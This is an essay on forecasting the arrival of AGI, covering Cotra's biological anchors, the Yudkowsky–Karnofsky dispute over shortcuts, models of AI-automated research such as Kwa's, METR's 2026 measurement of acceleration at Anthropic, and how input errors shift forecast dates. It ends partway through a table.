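Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answers Yudkowsky that Cotra's report allowed for AGI by some entirely different path. Cotra reasoned that once developers can afford the expensive route, they will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the compute requirement is a soft upper bound, and the existence of unknown shortcuts means her probabilities are too low. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when a lack of data or testing might delay it, and to understate the chance by 2075, when someone would probably have found another path.

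The idea that an extra route can only help is easy to write down. Let R be the chance that the known route has led to AGI by a certain date, and S the chance that a shortcut has. If the two are independent:

chance of AGI by that date = 1 − (1 − R) × (1 − S)

Suppose, for illustration, that the known route has a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2040, and that a shortcut has a 3% chance of doing so in each of the 14 years from 2027 through 2040. Then S, the chance that a shortcut produces AGI by 2040, is about 35%, and the overall chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 50% to 67%.

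But the known route sets an upper bound only if it can lead to AGI, and Yudkowsky rejects the bound for this reason. If the forecaster gives a 40% chance that no amount of compute would get the known methods to AGI, R falls from 50% to 30%, and the combined chance is 54%, only 4 points above the original R. People who expect a new paradigm often believe both that a better method exists and that the present one will fail. The first belief makes the forecast date earlier, and the second makes it later.

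Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. GPT-3's successors have done better than that. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the real GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model that does not reason at length before it answers, scores 137. The comparison is an imperfect test of his guess because OpenAI had also changed its methods. Still, it supports Karnofsky's more cautious claim that something "not too far off" the GPT design was a strong contender for transformative AI.

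The two chances may not be independent either. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already had. They could also train the best of them at full scale immediately, whereas much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. If he is right, a shortcut becomes more likely when the known route fails, which reduces the effect of doubts about that route. He expects only "a few months of confusion", which assumes that one of the alternatives works.

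A more serious problem with the claim that shortcuts can only bring the date forward is that the measured rate of algorithmic progress already includes past shortcuts. In the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain in language models since 2012. Anyone who extrapolates that gain assumes that another discovery of similar value will turn up, or that existing ones will keep becoming more valuable with scale. If neither happens, AGI will come later than the extrapolation implies. Forethought treats the importance of scale-dependent improvements as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

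A separate allowance for shortcuts makes sense in Cotra's model, because it assumes that the compute requirement halves too slowly to leave much room for them. A forecast that assumes algorithmic progress of 3x to 10x a year already includes shortcuts like those in the historical record. Any separate allowance should therefore cover only larger ones, or the forecast will count the same discoveries twice.

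### What past jumps looked like at the time

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. It raised the best score on a standard English-to-German test by about two points, to 28.4, with much less training compute. This was a clear improvement, but nobody could have predicted ChatGPT from it. The researchers planned to try the design on images, audio and video. Its central mechanism, attention, had been used as an add-on to translation systems since 2014, so the parts were already known. Much of the transformer's advantage over LSTMs appeared only later, as models grew.

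The 2022 correction to the balance between network size and training data was a different kind of surprise, because it fixed a mistake. OpenAI researchers had published the earlier rule in 2020, and other companies followed it. In December 2021, DeepMind released Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that roughly followed the rule. Less than four months later, DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights and about four times as much training data, used about the same compute, and did better on nearly every test. Outsiders could hardly have forecast this, since anyone who knew the rule was wrong would have stopped following it.

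Reasoning models are the best example of a shortcut that somebody foresaw. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professional poker players, joined OpenAI and announced that he would try to make such deliberate reasoning general. He suggested that paying a thousand times more for an answer might be worthwhile if it were a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview 14 months later. Brown named the direction and had some idea of how large the shortcut would be, but he was about to work on the problem himself. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people can seldom predict timing well more than two years ahead, and that those who can predict it well are mostly close to the work.

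Epoch AI's index shows how the two later advances affected overall capability:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 111 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |

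Chinchilla scored seven points higher than Gopher with about the same compute, although the margins of error are wide for such early models and overlap. GPT-3.5 had come out two weeks earlier with a higher score, so the correction didn't immediately advance the frontier. Later models benefited from it, but that benefit is hard to separate from their other improvements.

Reasoning models broke the trend. The best score rose by about 6.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, then by almost 18 in a similar period up to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several curves fit four measures of progress. For three of the measures, the best fit has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. There is a one-off jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models is two to three times as steep.

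The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI can't separate their effects. The estimated turning point in the index is April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It shows no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected.

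### How often do technologies jump?

Three cases from one field are too few to give a reliable rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, summarises a search for jumps in 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than 100 years on at least one measure. They included the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than any before it.

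Large jumps happen, but ten in 37 trends overstates how common they are, because the researchers picked many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump. Even AlexNet did not amount to ten years of progress in image recognition, though that comparison relied on only two years of earlier contest results.

Measuring shortcuts in years of progress is useful for AI too, because algorithms already improve quickly. Byrnes's method would need 50,000 times less compute than the largest training runs of 2026. Ordinary algorithmic progress would achieve the same reduction in about ten years at 3x a year, or in less than five at 10x a year. The full reduction would be larger, since today's largest models aren't yet AGI by his standard and nobody knows how much more compute they would need. By the same arithmetic, the transformer's measured advantage of 6x to 26x in small experiments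 equals between one and three years of progress.

### Has the shift Yudkowsky expected happened?

Early in 2026 Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten and judged that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind had not happened. He found only two changes in trend in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra made her forecast, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. He considered the second change real but too small to count as a new paradigm, since he compared a new paradigm to the change that made airplanes possible between 1900 and 1920.

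Later events mostly support him. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since GPT-5, with no sign of another bend. The best candidate for a break is Astra's large jump on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, but it looks more like progress on a particular weakness than a new paradigm because the broad index didn't bend. However, the index covers only released models, and leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

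The verdict is also less damaging to Yudkowsky than it may sound, because he predicted an unfamiliar route if AGI arrived around 2040 and allowed that an earlier AGI might use methods much like those of 2021. Five years without a paradigm shift are weak evidence about the next fourteen. Alexander gives him credit for reasoning that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would replace it. So far deep learning has succeeded. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but his reasoning gave no way to calculate its size.

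### A bound that most experts believed in

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated shortcuts for two of the most thoroughly studied problems in computing, the Fourier transform and multiplication. The Fourier transform breaks a signal down into the frequencies it contains, and since 1965 the standard method has needed on the order of n log n steps for n data points. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps as well. The new algorithms do each job in very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Most experts had believed n log n to be the best possible, according to Harvey's note on the multiplication algorithm that month.

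On November 24 OpenAI settled how many basic arithmetic operations a Fourier transform of n points needs in the standard linear-circuit model. The answer is about n times the square root of log n, and OpenAI proved that no method in that model can do better. Andreas Maier describes the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026).

The saving grows extremely slowly:

(n log n) / (n √(log n)) = √(log n)

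For a million data points, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. For a billion points, the square root is about 5.5. These figures ignore constant factors, which could make the new method slower than the old one on any input people actually use. The October algorithms saved much less. None of this makes AI noticeably cheaper to train, because most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication.

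The results show that sixty years without an improvement, together with a widespread belief among experts, can be poor evidence that no improvement exists. This weakens the argument that a better learning algorithm would have been found by now. It shouldn't change many minds about machine learning, though, because hardly anyone thought that today's training methods were the best possible. The results also don't suggest that the missing improvements are large, and a shortcut to AGI would have to improve efficiency by a factor of hundreds or thousands in practice.

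OpenAI could prove how far the improvement goes because the Fourier transform has an exact definition. AGI has no such definition, and forecasters have no comparable proof of how close today's training methods are to using the least compute possible.

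## What happens when AI does part of the remaining research?

AI generated the new algorithms for multiplication and the Fourier transform, so some algorithmic work no longer depends on a person having the idea. The forecasting formula doesn't account for this, because it uses constant rates that forecasters measured mostly in years when people did nearly all the research. If AI does a growing share of the research, the same gap will take less time to close.

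The million-fold gap in the earlier worked example takes 5.8 years to close at a steady 1.033 orders of magnitude a year. If that rate rises by 50% every year, the gap closes in 3.0 years. A forecaster who estimates the gap correctly but assumes a steady rate could therefore put the date almost three years too late.

### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Most models of this process start from the same research equation as the forecast of a compute slowdown, with research input of any kind in place of experimental compute:

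dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the accumulated gain, and R is research input, for instance the number of researchers. As before, a higher λ means that extra input helps more, and a higher β that ideas get harder to find sooner. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β

As software improves, the denominator grows, so a company has to keep adding researchers just to keep improving at the same rate.

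Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If running costs fall along with training costs, doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to S:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, more time if r is below 1, and the same time if r is exactly 1.

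Progress can accelerate gradually even when r is above the threshold of 1. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and when the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8 and the second doubling takes 6.4 months. Progress can still be much faster than before when r is below 1, because replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers greatly increases R at the start. In either case, software will eventually reach its limits.

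The ratio of 0.95 estimated for OpenAI measures the returns to experimental compute. AI researchers don't create more chips by working faster, so although the ratio is just below the threshold, we can't infer from it whether their own labour would be enough.

### Automating research task by task

AI is unlikely to take over research all at once, so Davidson's 2023 takeoff model divides AI research, chip research and the rest of the economy into many tasks. Each task has its own effective compute requirement. AI can do a task once the largest training run exceeds that requirement and there are enough chips to run the resulting model. People then move to the remaining tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute reaches the next requirement sooner.

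Davidson used simple division to estimate that it would take eight years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In his full model, where AI speeds up research along the way, the median was about three years.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, applies the same idea to the whole economy. As effective compute rises, AI does a larger share of all work, output grows, and investors put part of that output into more chips and more AI research. This loop depends on factories and capital markets, so it is probably slower than the one inside an AI company.

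### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a much simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa distrusts one of them in particular. The setting for how strongly the time-horizon trend bends upward can by itself move an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters, makes no use of time horizons, and also leaves out GATE's feedback through the economy. It follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

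dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and AI finishes the rest so quickly that nobody waits for them. The same amount of human labour therefore completes 1/(1 − f) times as much research. This multiplier is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

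The second equation makes f a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never gets there. The parameter v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 99% raises the ratio of automated to remaining tasks from 1 to 99, so with 1/v = 3:

required rise in effective compute = 99^3 ≈ 970,000

Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. The required rise is about 1,000-fold at 1.5 and 240 million-fold at 4.2.

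The remaining inputs are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses". They assume that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks and software efficiency was growing 5x a year. Compute is assumed to grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year. With these inputs, the median date for 99% automation is late 2032, though a later passage of the same note gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

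β and 1/v moved this date the most. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034, and a slow conversion of capability into automation pushes the date past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because in this model both grow very quickly.

Effective compute starts out growing 13x a year (5 × 2.6). With the middle values of Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v, 99% automation requires effective compute to rise about two million-fold. At a constant 13x a year, that would take 5.7 years and end in September 2031. The full model's median is about a year later, because the research speedup from AI doesn't quite make up for slower growth in compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

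The feedback is weak because Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, including that full automation never happens and that AI gets no better than people at choosing research directions. When automation is nearly complete, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the returns parameter is α × v / β. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 0.35 × 0.67 / 0.3, or about 0.78.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong conclusion to draw from guessed inputs. Kwa would like to test the model against past progress but says this probably isn't possible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

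### Does a shortage of compute cancel the gain?

Experts disagree about how much automation will matter. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes some observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who regard AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

The main technical objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips would have a very long queue for experiments. Economists represent this with a formula in which labour and compute can replace each other only to some extent:

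R = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C both equal 1 today, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on what unlimited labour can achieve with today's chips:

| ρ | Maximum speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.15 | about 100x |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Kwa reports that the AI Futures Model's median is −0.15 and that its plausible range includes zero, the value Kwa uses. Eli Lifland, one of that model's designers, told Kwa that zero seemed wrong because infinite compute would then give infinite progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa replies that this isn't so implausible, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the choice between zero and −0.15 has little effect. A value like −1 would have a large effect, and a forecaster who believes in such a value can dismiss most of the feedback.

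Even with no ceiling, a given increase in labour produces a proportionally smaller increase in progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even the 4x productivity gain its staff reported would less than double the pace of progress.

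*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while compute stayed constant, overall progress would be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it only shows that progress can continue without larger training runs. It assumes that algorithms could improve ten times as fast without more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

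Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is a better answer. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to find an improvement has in effect doubled the supply of chips. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, but Kwa's model doesn't. No one knows how far taste can improve beyond that of the best human researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, the evidence on these questions came mainly from staff surveys and measures of activity. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that standard economic assumptions still implied an uplift of more than 2x for each researcher if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

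METR then tried to measure the pace of progress itself, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

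The main public measurement of the acceleration uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier rate and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

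METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably helped start it in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

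METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made them think this could change soon.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying the information could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

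METR's independence does add some credibility, since it was willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

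### How much extra labour would that take?

Cotra reasons that if AI roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. The growth of training runs hasn't sped up, so software has to supply all of the acceleration, and she estimates that it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The rates from earlier sections give similar figures. With training compute growing 3.6x a year, software would have to improve 2.6 times as fast if its usual rate is 10x a year, and 3.2 times as fast if its usual rate is 3x.

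Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4x to 9x once she allows for uncertainty about AI's share. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and this brings her figure to roughly 10x. By 10x she means that every researcher works as if they had ten days for each day that passes, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people.

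The answer changes a great deal if labour matters less. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Speeding up software 2.5 times through labour alone would then take about 76 times as much labour:

2.5^(1/0.21) ≈ 76

In Kwa's model, this would mean that AI already does almost 99% of research tasks, which is hard to believe given what METR found AI still couldn't do. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI labour produced much of the effect. Experimental compute at about four times its expected level would have the same effect (2.5^(1/0.69) ≈ 3.8).

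### Other explanations

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks experimental compute is a likely cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can keep that growth steady while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but became less comfortable with them after more thought. The objection is serious because fairly little extra compute would be needed, but only Anthropic and METR can check it against Anthropic's records.

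*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The roughly twofold acceleration of the public capabilities index in 2024 was almost entirely due to OpenAI, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when they were still poor.

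This explanation accounts well for the timing, and also for the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers. It has to involve better methods of reinforcement learning, or more skill in using them, because METR's data on training compute also covered reinforcement learning. The redacted evidence might well refute this explanation, but if it is right, Anthropic's progress has moved to a faster rate and could stay there without speeding up further.

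A third possibility is that one unusually strong model distorts the trend. Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in April 2026, are larger than its previous best model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggested that above-trend training compute might explain the jump, which could then be temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying pace, but points out that the unreleased models in METR's chart do not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits it quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than 1.9x.

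The gap between benchmarks and real work is a problem for all of these estimates. Naam calculates that the benchmark trend implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company. That estimate is therefore about 12 minutes. Staff who can rely on AI only for 12-minute tasks are unlikely to be working ten times as fast. However, Anthropic could be ahead of OpenAI, and researchers can gain a lot from AI that fails often if they can spot its mistakes quickly.

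### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Taking 80% of METR's acceleration figure gives about the same factor (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15x to 1.3x.

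Lifland and colleagues made several new estimates of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
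| Davidson's toy model of software feedback | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic reports about itself. A mistake in either source would affect several rows at once. The date from Davidson's toy model also assumes that software progress can sustain its own acceleration, meaning that r is above 1.

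For the last row, the forecasters ran the model with many parameter values and discarded every run in which AI had not sped up progress 1.7x by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May makes the date later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the runs that met the November condition. Filtering is a sound way to update a model that is basically right. But when fewer than 4% of runs match the evidence, the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons.

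The surviving runs suggest that this happened, since in the median case AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the six-day research runs in which AI agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses, or with METR's finding about the most important parts of training. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error but could not reach strong conclusions.

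Their final forecast, which combines these results with judgement, is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. Some other forecasters also moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon.

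Tadepalli points out that the evidence for a Superhuman AI Researcher is weaker evidence for AGI. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will then have to wait for data that programming can't supply, such as the results of slow, messy work in the outside world. METR studied how fast AI research is going at one company, and its measurements aren't evidence for or against that view. The forecasters are also less confident about the step to AGI, so they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

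## How does uncertainty about these quantities change the forecast date?

Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved some of its forecast dates more than a year earlier. A forecast can change that much even if nobody made a mistake, because ordinary disagreements about the inputs to the forecasting formula lead to dates that differ by several years.

### From input errors to years

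Suppose that training compute grows 3.6x a year and that algorithms improve 10x a year, as Ho guessed in February 2026. With a remaining gap of six orders of magnitude, chosen only for illustration, the wait is:

6 / (log10(3.6) + log10(10)) = 6 / 1.556 ≈ 3.9 years

Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress was 2x to 50x a year. The table below covers that range and varies the gap by two orders of magnitude in either direction. That variation is small compared with the 22 orders of magnitude that Cotra's distribution spans.

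| Remaining gap | Algorithms at 2x a year | Algorithms at 10x a year | Algorithms at 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 4.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 7.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 9.3 years | 5.1 years | 3.5 years |

At the middle rate, each extra order of magnitude in the gap delays the forecast date by about eight months, however far away the target is. An error in the rate shifts the date more when the target is further away. If algorithms improve 2x a year instead of 10x, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 3.1 years longer to close, and a gap of twelve takes 6.3 years longer.

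The results skew toward late dates because the growth rate is in the denominator. On a logarithmic scale, 2x and 50x are equally far from 10x, but with a six-order gap, 50x brings the date forward by only 1.2 years, while 2x delays it by 3.1. A faster rate can bring the date forward by at most 3.9 years, but a slow enough rate can delay it by decades. If all nine cases in the table were equally likely, the median wait would be 3.9 years and the mean 4.5.

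### The 2020 forecast in hindsight

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at 2052. Astral Codex Ten compares its assumptions with figures that Epoch AI measured later. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year and that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year in total. Epoch AI's figures were 3x and 10.7x. (By coincidence, Epoch AI also found 3.6x, but for physical compute alone.)

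Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than a requirement of 10^35, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution. Counting from 2020, that gap would close in about 2042 at Cotra's growth rate and about 2032 at Epoch AI's. Cotra's published median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow and algorithmic gains to approach their maximum.

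Correcting one input at a time shows which of them did the damage:

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Time to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 3.6x a year | 22 years |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7x a year | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3x a year | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7x a year | 12 years |

Cotra forecast chip prices and spending quite well, though she didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Most of the error came from algorithms. She started from the 1.7x annual improvement that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition, then reduced it. Without the reduction, she would have forecast about 18 years for the twelve orders of magnitude. The reduction accounts for nearly four years of the error, and another five came from language models improving faster than image recognition had.

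Davidson's 2023 model used similar growth rates and gave a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. Even that correction may be too small, since 3x a year is at the low end of the defensible rates. At 10x a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take under eight years, which puts the date at 2028.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that Cotra's choice of anchors hardly mattered. Its better reason is that the high and low anchors roughly offset each other, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the median. Its other reason, that the differences between the anchors are small next to twelve orders of magnitude, is wrong. The medians of her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders apart, or almost 13 years at her growth rate.

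### Who noticed the weak input?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected at the time that Cotra's model depended on Moore's law continuing. In an aside, nostalgebraist said readers should take the results with "an even bigger grain of salt" because the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things". Computing power has kept growing, so the main objection hasn't mattered so far, but the forecast of algorithmic progress turned out to cause the most error.

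Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, criticized Cotra more generally for spreading the compute requirement over a huge range while using single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. Her range of dates therefore reflected uncertainty about the size of the gap but almost none about how fast it would close. A forecaster who thought algorithms might improve by 1.3x, 3x or 10x a year would get 22, 13 or 8 years from Cotra's other inputs, even with the requirement held fixed.

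Hobbhahn also reran the model with different inputs. In his best guess, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. He assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's, and he gave the evolution and genome anchors less weight. The median date moved from 2052 to 2036, or to 2032 with his more aggressive inputs.

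Estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, would have moved the date the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
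|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters estimated algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, although their question covered only image recognition. Their overall forecast was still much worse because they expected so little growth in spending. A training run in 2023 had already exceeded their figure for the largest run of 2024. The most aggressive inputs in their 90% range gave 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100.

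When asked directly, they were even more sceptical, giving a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070, whereas their own inputs to Cotra's model implied about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. A separate question asked about such growth by 2100, and the median answer was 3%, lower than for 2070 despite the extra thirty years. Hadshar found the same inconsistency among the experts. We can't learn much about the distant end of the distribution from answers like these.

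### When do errors cancel?

Some forecast dates do not change when the estimate of algorithmic progress is wrong. In the earlier calculation from the time-horizon trend, Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs put an Automated Coder 5.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, or 69 months at 10x a year. Suppose effective compute is actually growing 36x a year because algorithms are improving faster than the forecaster believed. Each doubling of the time horizon must then have taken more effective compute than the forecaster estimated, so the gap is 9.0 orders of magnitude. At 36x a year, closing that gap also takes 69 months.

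The error cancels because the forecaster used the growth rate to calculate the gap:

gap = length of the trend in years × yearly growth

An estimate based on the brain has no such protection. If the 5.8 orders of magnitude had come from one, growth of 36x a year would close the gap in about 45 months, two years sooner.

An anchor that someone fixed in an earlier year is more exposed, because the rate then counts twice. It determines how far algorithms have already come and how fast they will cover the rest. Take a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the largest training runs of 2026 at 10^27 FLOP, and compute that keeps growing 3.6x a year:

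| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Gap left in 2026 | Further wait |
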